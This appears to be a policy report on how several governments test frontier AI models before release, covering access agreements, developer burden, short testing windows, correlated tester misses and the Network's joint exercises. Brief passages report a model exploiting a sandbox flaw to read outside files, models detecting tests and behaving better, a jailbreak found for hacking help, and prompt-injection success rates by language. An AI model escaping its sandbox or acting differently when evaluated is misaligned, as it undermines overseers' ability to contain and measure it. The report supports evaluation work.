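# When several governments test one AI model: duplicated work, confidentiality and mutual recognition of results

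## Which governments test frontier models, and on what footing

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time of its release. Developers test these models before release, and since 2023 a few governments have tested some of them too. Pre-deployment testing means testing before release by someone outside the developer. Private firms and non-profits do some of it. Governments have their own reason to take part, because they hold secret knowledge about weapons, cyberattacks and likely attackers that they can build into their tests.

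Britain and the United States started early. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the initials AISI. The US AI Safety Institute followed in February 2024, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in 2026 it took the name on its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind.

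The United States has most of the frontier developers, but its testing centre is smaller than Britain's. The US centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, based on figures in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. A comparison from the Japan AI Safety Institute lists more than 200 staff at the UK institute in September 2025, including about 90 specialists, and about 30 staff at the US centre in 2024.

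### What a tester receives, does and hands back

A tester usually gets access to a model through a programming interface, while the developer keeps the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on its own servers. The tester can use the interface to send thousands of prompts and collect the answers. The developer normally also provides documents, such as descriptions of the model and of the developer's own tests.

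Test results depend on which version of the model the tester gets. A model on general release refuses many dangerous requests, and a refusal shows very little about what the model could do for someone who got around it. Developers therefore sometimes supply a reduced-safeguard version, which has weaker refusals or none. They do so "frequently" for the US centre, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A tester also needs the ordinary version to measure how well the safeguards hold.

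For the tests themselves, one detailed public description is the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It predates the institute's change of name, so the priorities may have moved since. The institute then looked at four areas:

- misuse, chiefly help with chemical and biological weapons and with cyberattacks
- effects on people and society, such as manipulation of beliefs
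- autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out long sequences of actions without a person in charge
- the strength of the safeguards

The US centre's current list of priorities is shorter. NIST tells it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

The British methods varied in how much work they took. In the least laborious, software asks the model large sets of questions, and a second language model grades the answers against marking schemes written by human experts. Agent tests give the model tools and a task, often to break into a target computer system and find a "flag", a hidden piece of text. In red teaming, human experts try to get dangerous help out of the model. The most laborious method is the uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with an alternative such as an ordinary internet search.

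Because testers have little time before a launch, the AI Security Institute arranged these methods in three tiers, each of which could trigger the next. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they suggested a jump in some dangerous ability, staff spent another one to two weeks on tests that needed manual work, such as tailoring prompts to the model or devising new attacks on its safeguards. A large jump, or a worrying result from the manual tests, led to full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which could take several more weeks. Testing a model in all three tiers would therefore take over a month. The institute described the scheme as a work in progress and an ideal, so these durations are better read as plans than as a record of actual tests.

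Testers give their findings to the developer, ideally in time to repair a weak safeguard before launch, and to their own government. The public may or may not see a summary. In the United States, officials from several agencies can take part in the tests, some of which may happen in classified settings. NIST announced that by May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models still unreleased at that date. Testers do not issue certificates. The AI Security Institute considered the science "too nascent" for a tester to vouch that a system is safe, and intended its tests to inform other people's decisions about release.

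### Two institutes, one model

Under parallel access, two or more governments each get their own access to the same unreleased model in the same period. Britain and the United States have worked this way since 2024. The developer signs separate agreements with the UK institute and the US centre, each body runs its own tests, and the two share findings under a memorandum between themselves. In August 2024 the US centre, then an institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and planned to give both companies feedback "in close collaboration with its partners" in Britain, according to the release as reproduced on longform.social. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that Microsoft also has separate agreements with the two bodies. NIST's news list includes joint work by the two bodies under the name CAISI,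 which the US centre took only in June 2025, so the collaboration outlasted a change of administration in Washington.

By May 2026 the US centre had agreements with five developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed that month, and the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued in revised form, as a spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. All five are American or, like the London-based Google DeepMind, have an American parent. For practical purposes, the United States is therefore the home government (the government of the country where the developer is based) of all five, and any other government that wants to test their models is asking a foreign company.

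### The ten members of the Network

Many of the governments that might ask to test a frontier model already belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its ten members are the United States, Canada, Britain, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. France is represented twice, through its own institute and as part of the EU.

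The members founded the Network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has since changed its name and narrowed its purpose, which the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes as strengthening the science behind evaluation. The Network, the UK institute and the US centre have all dropped "Safety" from their names. The UK coordinates the Network in 2026, and the members completed their first guidance document around the time of a meeting in Seoul that July. They have also run joint exercises on publicly available models.

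A government that joins the Network still needs an agreement with the developer, or a law, to get access to unreleased models. The UK and the US have both tested unreleased models many times. The EU's case is less clear. In September 2026 its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5, which Anthropic had never made generally available. But neither the European Commission nor Anthropic had disclosed which configuration ENISA received, as The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out. A model that selected customers already use is also not quite the same as one that hasn't launched.

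Japan's government and some of its banks got access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos in June 2026, according to *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (Asia News Network, 2026). They wanted it to find weak points in their own systems, which makes them users of the model rather than testers of it. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) describes its role as examining evaluation methods, creating standards and acting as the national hub for AI safety. Its comparison with the British and American bodies lists access to frontier models for them, and guides and manuals for Japan.

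It is unclear whether Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, Korea and Singapore have pre-release access to frontier models. The Network's accounts of its work in 2026 do not list which members have it. Developers and governments need not publish their agreements, so the absence of a published agreement is weak evidence either way.

### Goodwill and law

Both established testers, the UK institute and the US centre, depend on voluntary agreements. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain that the UK institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that Parliament would have to legislate to give it one. They also report that the arrangement proved fragile in autumn 2026, when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the British and access lapsed for 17 days. A US company has more to lose by refusing the US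 centre, because its home government can influence its export licences, federal contracts and foreign partnerships.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to run its own evaluations of general-purpose models through its AI Office (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a provider that refuses access faces a fine.

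### Four things governments can share

Proposals to "share" the testing of AI models conflate at least four separate things: access, test methods, results and decisions. Each has a different owner and different drawbacks to sharing it, and a government can share one without sharing the other three.

The developer controls who can use the model. The UK institute cannot share its access with Canada without the company's consent, and each additional body given access increases the number of people who can see an unreleased product, possibly in a version with reduced safeguards.

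Test methods are the questions, tasks, software and scoring rules. They belong to the testers, so sharing them takes nothing from the developer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that several other national institutes, including the American one, already use Inspect, the UK institute's free software for running evaluations. The Network works mainly on methods. Sharing them has limits, because a good set of questions about making a pathogen is dangerous, and a set that leaks into a model's training data no longer measures anything. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute has argued for openness about a test's aims and methods alongside "selective disclosure" of such material.

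Test results can range from one sentence ("no serious concern in biology") to the full record of every prompt and answer, and a developer's confidentiality terms may allow a tester to share the sentence but not the record. The results' value to a second government depends on comparability, or how far it can read two testers' results for the same model on the same scale. If one institute allows a model ten attempts at each hacking task and another allows one, the first will report a higher success rate for the same model. In its 2026 guidance, the Network therefore asks testers to pay attention to the settings under which a model produces its answers and the criteria for scoring them.

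Once a government has the results, it can decide to let the model on to the market, demand a fix, warn the operators of power stations, or do nothing. Some testers have no such decision to share. The UK institute does not rule on whether a company may release a model, whereas the Commission can, in an extreme case, order a provider to withdraw one. France's institute advises testers who are short of time to settle first what decision a test will inform and for whom. If the answers differ between countries, the tests each country needs may differ too.

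Governments already share results and decisions in other industries, and three terms from that practice recur in the AI debate. Reliance means using another authority's findings as evidence while still making one's own decision. Mutual recognition goes further, in that each party agrees to accept the other's test results or decisions without repeating the work. A lead tester is a government body that tests a model on behalf of others and gives them its findings, so they receive results instead of access to the model.

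The US centre is the obvious candidate for lead tester because it sits in the developers' home country and has agreements with all five. It is also an awkward choice, because its duties, as NIST lists them, include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and those governments would have to trust its findings. By November 2026 it had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent head, and had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. South Korea or Kenya might accept its results but would want to see how the centre reached them.

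The British-American arrangement avoided most of these difficulties because it was small. With two testers and one developer, the developer needs an agreement with each tester and the testers need one with each other, for a total of three. With ten testers, the same plan would require ten agreements with the developer and forty-five among the testers. A single agreement across the Network could replace the forty-five, but the developer would still need separate agreements with ten testers, each with its own staff, security arrangements and questions in the weeks before a launch.

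## What each additional tester costs a developer before a launch

Each additional government tester gives a developer more work in the weeks before a launch. The developer signs a contract, checks the tester's security, sets up an interface, supplies a version of the model with weaker safeguards, answers questions, passes on changes to the model, reviews the findings and fixes any problems the tester finds. Some of this work carries over from one launch to the next, and some serves every tester at once. The rest must be repeated for every tester at every launch, and it grows fastest as more governments ask for access.

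### From contract to repairs

The contract sets out what the tester may see, how it must store the material and what it may publish. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) list the usual measures, including non-disclosure agreements, agreed rules for the tests, accounts that expire automatically and logs of who opened which files. They warn that a developer may lack staff with the experience or time to set these up.

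A developer does most of this work once for each tester, though contracts do come up for revision. The US centre renegotiated its 2024 agreements to match new directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to the announcement reproduced in OrangeSlices' *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. With ten governments on the list, a developer could expect one or another to reopen its terms fairly often.

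Security checks recur at every launch because a setup that contained the last model may not contain the next. Anthropic offers vetted users Claude Mythos, which is the same model as the generally released Claude Fable but with looser safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, during outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox (the closed-off environment it was running in) and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity. Testers do some of the security work themselves. The AI Security Institute gives separate code names to each developer and each pre-launch exercise, and limits knowledge of the exercise to a named list of staff.

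Customers cannot yet reach an unreleased model, so the developer has to open a private connection and set aside computing capacity for it. Ordinary customer limits are too low, since a tester who reaches them may get too few answers for a statistically sound result. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, that it sets a separate quota for each testing partner, depending on the partner's needs and the type of test. Long agent tests use a lot of capacity. In its contribution to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the UK institute says it ran an early version of Mythos 5 ten times through an attack on one simulated company network, and that it thought a larger allowance of text per attempt would probably have improved the scores.

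Testers also want the developer to keep no record of their prompts. OpenAI offers this before launch on request, where technically feasible. The developer can reuse the connection at the next launch, but has to provide the capacity and quota again each time.

A developer can give a reduced-safeguard version of a model to more testers at little extra cost. The UK institute asks for a "helpful-only" model, one without the training that teaches it to refuse, alongside the version that will go on sale. It also wants to be able to switch the safety filters on and off and to train the model further on its own material. Developers need a helpful-only version for their own tests anyway, and they can give every tester the same one. But each additional tester increases the risk that someone will misuse it. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses such a version to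 help with a cyberattack. OpenAI and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that they had supplied helpful-only versions, while Google DeepMind had only switched off the filters.

Testers' questions take up the time of a few specific employees. The UK institute wants regular technical discussions, before and during a test, with the staff who have most experience of evaluating the model. It asks them how to get the best performance out of the model, what safeguards are planned and what the developer's own tests found. Testers can also ask for a lot of information. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR's own tests were a small supplement. If ten governments each sent a different questionnaire, the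 same few employees would have to answer all ten while also preparing the launch.

Developers keep training and adjusting a model until shortly before release, so testers often work on a snapshot, a copy saved partway through. Charnock and colleagues note that the model may change enough over 20 business days to make the tested version a poor guide to the released one. Developers deal with this by sending more than one version. OpenAI gave outside testers early snapshots of GPT-5 and then the candidates for launch. xAI said that it had released the exact version used in the last round of tests. The UK institute has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model that resembles the final one, but it said that how similar the two must be is an open question. With each new snapshot, every tester must either repeat its work or report on an outdated version, and the developer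 has to support whichever it chooses.

Someone inside the company has to read each tester's findings. Anthropic tries to reproduce its outside testers' early results and compares them with its own, for both the snapshots and the final version. OpenAI writes a summary of each evaluator's findings for publication and asks the evaluator to confirm the facts. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also review, and may redact, what testers want to publish about their work before a launch, according to the Future of Life Institute. This work grows with the number of reports, even if several of them describe the same weakness.

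Repair work, by contrast, grows with the number of distinct flaws. The law firm Burges Salmon summarises two cases at OpenAI. In the first, the US centre found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. Under certain conditions, they let an attacker control a user's session and impersonate the user. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. In the second, the UK institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which led OpenAI to change the products, its policy enforcement and the training of its filters. It would be odd to count these repairs as a burden of testing, since the flaws were there anyway. But a repair can lead to more testing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* recounts that after Amazon reported a way round the model's safeguards,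 Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and researchers from the US centre tested the filter.

Suppose a developer has *n* testers and launches *r* models a year. Let *S* be the yearly cost of keeping one tester under contract, *P* the cost of preparing one model for outside testing, however many testers there are, and *V* the cost of supporting one tester through one launch, including quotas, questions, repeat runs and reviews. The yearly total is then about *nS + rP + nrV*. With five launches a year, going from two testers to ten raises the contract cost from 2*S* to 10*S* and the support cost from 10*V* to 50*V*, while the preparation cost stays at 5*P*. A standard contract would lower *S*, but most of the growth would remain.

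### How long outside testers have had

Public information on access periods is patchy. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked which developers had given the UK institute their latest models before release. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no running commentary on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The available information comes mostly from system cards, which developers publish with a new model to describe its abilities and the tests they ran. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the periods given in system cards and testers' reports up to April 2026. An AI model drafted the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so single entries could be wrong. The last two rows of the table below come from Anthropic's 2026 system cards, and the others come from that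 list.

| Model and launch | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | about one week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute | access began 7 days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
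| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US centre | one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US centre | one week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio (biosecurity group) | 8 days |
| Claude Fable 5 (cyber safeguards), June 2026 | UK institute | two to three days by the interim report |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

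In this table the two governments had about a week or less, and METR had one to three weeks. That may have more to do with the company than with the kind of tester, because all the government entries are for Anthropic's models. The Future of Life Institute's figures for 2025 are higher. It asked companies for the longest continuous access they had given any outside evaluator before a launch. OpenAI answered two to three weeks, Google DeepMind three to five, and xAI more than five. Neither Google DeepMind nor xAI named its evaluators, which makes their answers hard to check.

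The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate length for most evaluations. METR had half that time to test Mythos 5.1. The UK institute had three working days to test Opus 4.6, less than the one to two weeks it allows for its lightest tier of tests, including checking and reporting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that independent evaluators have rarely had access more than a few weeks before a launch.

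Most complaints that test periods are shrinking concern the years before 2025. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, and some outsiders had GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024. By that September, METR had 12 days with one of OpenAI's new reasoning models and six with another. Since early 2025, reported periods have ranged from a few days to three weeks, with no clear trend.

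Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The UK institute's work on Fable 5 fits that description. Within hours, its staff found a way to get answers to single questions about hacking, and in about two more days they extended it to some longer tasks. When Anthropic launched the model, they were still testing and had not yet made the method work reliably for complete long tasks. The institute described its results as interim and its testing window as "compressed".

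A developer can make up for some of the missing time by giving testers deeper access. If testers can see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, for instance, they need fewer samples to measure its performance. This saves days but reveals more about how the model works.

### An illustrative schedule for ten testers

Suppose, for illustration, that all ten members of the Network want to test one new model before its release, and each needs two weeks.

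If the governments take turns, testing lasts 20 weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, just under ten weeks later. If testing had begun the day Fable 5.1 was ready, the fifth government would still have been testing it when Fable 5.2 came out, and the other five would have spent the next ten weeks on a superseded model. The gap between releases can be even shorter because Anthropic has other lines of models. Its Opus 5 came out between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September.

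If all ten test in parallel, they finish in two weeks, but the developer has to run ten interfaces at once. The total support needed hardly changes. If each tester keeps one engineer busy, both plans take 20 engineer-weeks. Instead of one engineer for 20 weeks, the parallel plan takes ten engineers for two weeks, just when they are also needed for the launch. All ten reports then arrive together at the end, and a new snapshot in the second week would make all ten sets of results outdated.

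As a compromise, the governments could test in two groups of five, which would take four weeks and keep five interfaces open at a time. If each test lasted the EU Code's 20 business days, testing one at a time would take 40 weeks, and testing all at once would take four of the ten weeks between the two Fable releases. The United States has created a voluntary preview of up to 30 days, which RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes as coming before access for any other trusted partner. If the other nine governments had to wait for the preview to end, any of these schedules would grow by about four weeks.

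At the current pace of releases, governments therefore cannot test one after another unless most of them accept testing after launch. They can test in parallel if the developer can find enough staff to support them.

Each additional government also needs an access agreement with each developer. Five developers and ten governments need 50 agreements, ten for each developer and five for each government. The US centre already has all five of its agreements. A new government would need five more, and a new developer would need ten before every member of the Network could test its first model.

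### How heavy is the burden?

Developers objected early to the work that each additional tester adds. In 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, told Politico that AI companies could not be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction". He added that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Meta had an interest here, since Politico's sources said it had not given the British institute access to its coming models. But Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic, which was then discussing with the British how such tests might work, also told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out.

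Belfield (2024), a supporter of regulation, raises the same objection in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Belfield proposes an international agency for AI modelled on the one for nuclear energy and expects government institutes to test every new generation of frontier models, but predicts that companies will resist giving access in many different tailored ways, supplying the same information repeatedly, and waiting through repeated rounds of tests that produce the same evidence. Belfield argues that this duplication is a reason for the institutes to work together, and that companies would welcome some harmonisation.

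Developers' complaint about additional testers is most convincing when it concerns time and staff. A rich company can buy more computing capacity, but it cannot quickly hire another person who has spent months studying an unreleased model. It also cannot recover the weeks it loses if a competitor launches first. The tenth tester may take as much of those people's time as the first while telling the company much less that is new. The load would be heavier if governments also wanted evaluators working inside the company with access to its live systems, a practice that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes as underdeveloped.

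The counterargument is that these costs are small compared with the cost of making a frontier model. Belfield agrees, expecting the cost of complying with regulation to be a small fraction of the cost of development. Belfield gives no figure, but a deliberately high estimate supports the claim. If a developer spent $10 million, the US centre's whole yearly budget, on supporting each of ten governments, the total would be $100 million. Belfield expected single training runs to cost billions of dollars before long, and tens of billions after that. The support would equal 10% of the cost of a $1 billion run, and the true share is probably far lower, since the US centre's $10 million pays for work with five developers and much else.

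Belfield's premise that a company would train a frontier model once or twice a year was reasonable in 2024 but is now outdated. Anthropic has since released three versions of Fable in five months. At that pace, testing is still a small expense, but there is much less time for it before each launch.

Developers can delay a launch when they see a reason to. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after it concluded that the model might reach the "critical" level for hacking ability in its own safety rules, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Earlier, after a security incident involving the company Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training to strengthen its defences, according to its *Path to Astra*. That pause lasted two weeks, as long as the parallel round in the example above. But OpenAI made both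 decisions itself, about risks it had identified, and it might not wait as long for a foreign institute. Anthropic launched Fable 5 while the British were still testing it.

Neither side has much evidence. No developer appears to have published the staff hours, computing costs or days of delay caused by a government test, which are the figures needed to settle the argument. Charnock and colleagues describe strain on developers' staff as a risk but don't measure it. They think companies can probably reduce it by adopting standard terms and appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation. They also note that companies often agree to outside assessments that no law requires, which suggests that the benefits may outweigh the burden. This is fair evidence about the first few testers, which companies chose for themselves, but weak evidence about a tenth that they did not choose. On the available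 evidence, financial cost is a weak reason to refuse another tester, and staff time before a launch is a plausible but unmeasured one.

### Testers are short of staff too

Most governments could not make use of access to a model now, even if developers offered it to ten of them. Even the US centre has far fewer staff than the UK institute. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said in September 2026 that the UK institute has more overall capacity, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) calls the UK institute the only well-resourced one in the world.

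Frequent releases strain testers more than developers, because a tester has to keep up with every developer's launches. If five developers each launched a model every ten weeks, there would be 26 launches a year. At two weeks per test, one team would be testing for all 52 weeks, with no time to write new tests or take holidays. If each test took the EU Code's 20 business days, a government would need two teams working continuously. Each team would need specialists in hacking, biology and chemistry, and ten governments would be hiring from the same small pool.

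Testers also have to do much of their work before they get access to the model. To meet short deadlines, Britain's AI Security Institute designs and reviews its experiments and drafts its report of results in advance, so that its staff can start as soon as access begins. A new institute has to build all of this before its first test. Existing methods may still not suit a new model. For Fable 5, the AI Security Institute had to adapt its methods substantially to long tasks that the model carries out by itself.

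Experienced private testers face the same limit. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deceptive behaviour in AI models, received a first snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, ahead of a launch on 5 February. It judged that developing the experiments it needed would take significant time, and it gave Anthropic no formal assessment. By then, Anthropic had arranged access and supplied two versions of the model.

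## What a second government's test adds, and whether results can be compared

Another government tester is worth adding if it is likely to find a danger the others missed or catch one of their mistakes. If two institutes send the same questions to the same model through the same software and grade the answers by the same rules, they will get nearly the same score, and the second test can do neither. A second test is useful when the team works independently enough to get right what the first team got wrong, by writing its own code, choosing its own tasks or attacking the safeguards in a different way.

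The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, makes a similar distinction for outside testers in general. Some check a developer's safety claims, while others add specialist knowledge or extra capacity in busy periods. The US centre and the UK institute have done the second kind of work for OpenAI, since they found different flaws in its products.

### The chance that both testers miss a danger

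Suppose a new model has a dangerous ability, and each of two testers has the same chance, *p*, of missing it. If one tester's miss has no bearing on the other's, the chance that both miss it is *p* × *p*. In practice, whatever defeats one tester often defeats the other too. The correlation between their misses, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the testers always miss the same things. The chance that both miss the ability is then:

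*P*(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

The second term comes from treating each tester's result as a score, with 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each score then has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The covariance of the two scores is the chance that both testers miss, minus *p*². The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, and rearranging that gives the formula.

If each tester misses the ability 30% of the time, two independent testers both miss it 9% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of ρ = 0.8, both miss it about 26% of the time (0.09 + 0.8 × 0.21), only slightly below the 30% for one tester alone. The second tester would then catch only 14% of the cases the first one missed, compared with 70% if the two were independent.

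The figure for ten testers requires a further assumption. A simple one is that a single common cause decides the outcome for everyone in a share ρ of cases, and each tester succeeds or fails independently in the rest. (For two testers, this gives the same formula.) With *p* = 0.3 and ρ = 0.8, all ten members of the Network would miss the ability 24% of the time. Adding the eight governments after the second would reduce the risk by about two percentage points. If all ten were independent, they would all miss it about six times in a million.

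The second tester's skill matters as well as its independence. Suppose the second tester is a new institute that misses the ability 80% of the time. Even if its misses are unrelated to the first tester's, the chance that the ability goes undetected falls only from 30% to 24%.

All these values are illustrative. No government appears to have published an estimate of how often its testers miss a dangerous ability, or how often two institutes miss the same one. The formula still shows what to look for in an additional tester, and it gives a reason to worry about anything that makes testers alike.

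### Why testers miss the same things

Governments increasingly use the same testing software. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends common tools such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot because they reduce programming errors and make results easier to repeat. But a fault in Inspect could affect every institute that uses it. Whether sharing tools is worthwhile depends on how much it improves each tester. For example, two testers might each miss 30% of dangers, with no correlation between their misses (ρ = 0). If sharing tools raised ρ to 0.8, each would have to cut its miss rate below about 11% for the pair to miss fewer dangers than before.

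Governments that share a question set can make identical mistakes, as happened in the Network's 2025 exercise on AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two faulty tasks in Intercode, a public set of hacking puzzles. One required a file from the internet, which the test computer could not reach, and both models failed it on all ten attempts. The instructions for the other gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four failures in ten attempts. Any government that ran these puzzles on the same set-up would have underestimated the models in the same way.

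Short access has a similar effect. Two institutes given the same snapshot for the same few days will probably both start with their fastest tests and find the obvious weaknesses. Neither will have time for the slower work where their different skills would show.

Every government's test may also make a model look safer than it is, because models sometimes detect that they are being tested and may behave better when they do. In the English part of the agent exercise, Seah and colleagues found at least two cases where one model detected the test and five where the other did. NAAIMES warns that a model may detect a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this is still a research problem.

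Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, favours sharing a good deal, partly because it spares institutes unnecessary duplication and companies conflicting demands. But the paper argues that some duplication is valuable in a young field, and that institutes that share too much or try to avoid all duplication risk a research "monoculture", in which everyone depends on the same methods. Thurnherr adds that an institute may find it harder to correct a strategy once several others have adopted it.

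Thurnherr mentions this danger only briefly and leaves its likelihood to future research. The faulty Intercode tasks are a small example of it and suggest a remedy. Institutes can share the software that sends prompts and keeps records, where originality has little value, while each writes some of its own questions and attacks.

### What one government can test better than the others

Governments with secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks have the clearest reason to run their own tests. Questions about building a weapon are useful only if the tester knows the right answers, and some of those answers are classified. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's AI safety institute wrote for the industry department, ISED, allows for sharing dangerous test material with carefully vetted recipients who need it. Even so, the United States could hardly give nine other governments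 its classified questions about nuclear weapons. These tests are probably also the least correlated with anyone else's, since no other institute can copy them. But outsiders cannot check how much they add, because governments disclose so little about them.

Public evidence exists for a second speciality, language. In the Network's multilingual exercise, the Japanese team tried prompt injection, in which a user's text tries to override the model's original instructions. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that this worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and on the other 33% in Japanese and 23% in English. A tester working only in English would have missed much of the first model's weakness. The effect of language varies, and in French the average gap with English was only about one percentage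 point, although it was larger in some categories.

Fluent speakers also notice translation errors that change a test. In one English prompt, a user asked for help to "forge" someone's handwriting. The Malay version used a word that means "copy", so the model received a much more innocent request.

Countries also have different laws. Canada's institute wrote the Cantonese section of the exercise and judged the answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* to test whether a model would help infringe copyright. But Eliot's copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so helping would not have broken Canadian law. Governments may also set different limits for the same danger. Thurnherr regards acceptable risk as a political decision that each jurisdiction might rightly want to make for itself, while the likelihood of a harmful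 event is a matter for shared evidence.

A government's language and laws are weaker reasons for it to have its own access to a model than its secret knowledge is. In the multilingual exercise, Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages, and the other members read and marked the answers. Kenya could judge a model's Kiswahili without access to the model. A government with its own legal limit could apply it to another tester's results, if they were detailed enough. Sharing results works less well for red teaming, where an expert reads each answer before choosing the next attack and therefore needs to use the model directly.

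### Three joint exercises

One government can use another's results only if both understand what the numbers mean. The Network has run three joint exercises to find out how far its members' results agree and why they differ. The models tested were already available and have long since been superseded, so the lessons about method are now more useful than the scores.

#### The pilot of November 2024

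The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives their scores on two public benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up.

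| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, % correct | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| SQuAD2.0, F1 score (out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The three institutes prepared the mathematics test in much the same way. Each gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight. Singapore's first score was still 6.5 points below the American one. The institutes exchanged code and records, read the model's answers together, and traced the differences to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text it let the model write. Replication was useful here because comparing results with two other teams led Singapore to correct its score by more than six points.

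The gap on the reading test had a different cause. The British and Singaporeans gave the model basic instructions, while the Americans asked it to reason first and spent extra time improving their prompts for this benchmark. The model scored 9.4 points higher in the American test than in the British one. Neither side had made an error, since the British had measured what the model did with simple instructions and the Americans what it could do with careful preparation. But if a score of 80 had been the limit for a dangerous ability, the Americans would have reported that the model was over it, and the other two that it was safely below.

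A third benchmark, run by the Americans alone, tested the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples in the prompts were all in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages.

#### The multilingual exercise of 2025

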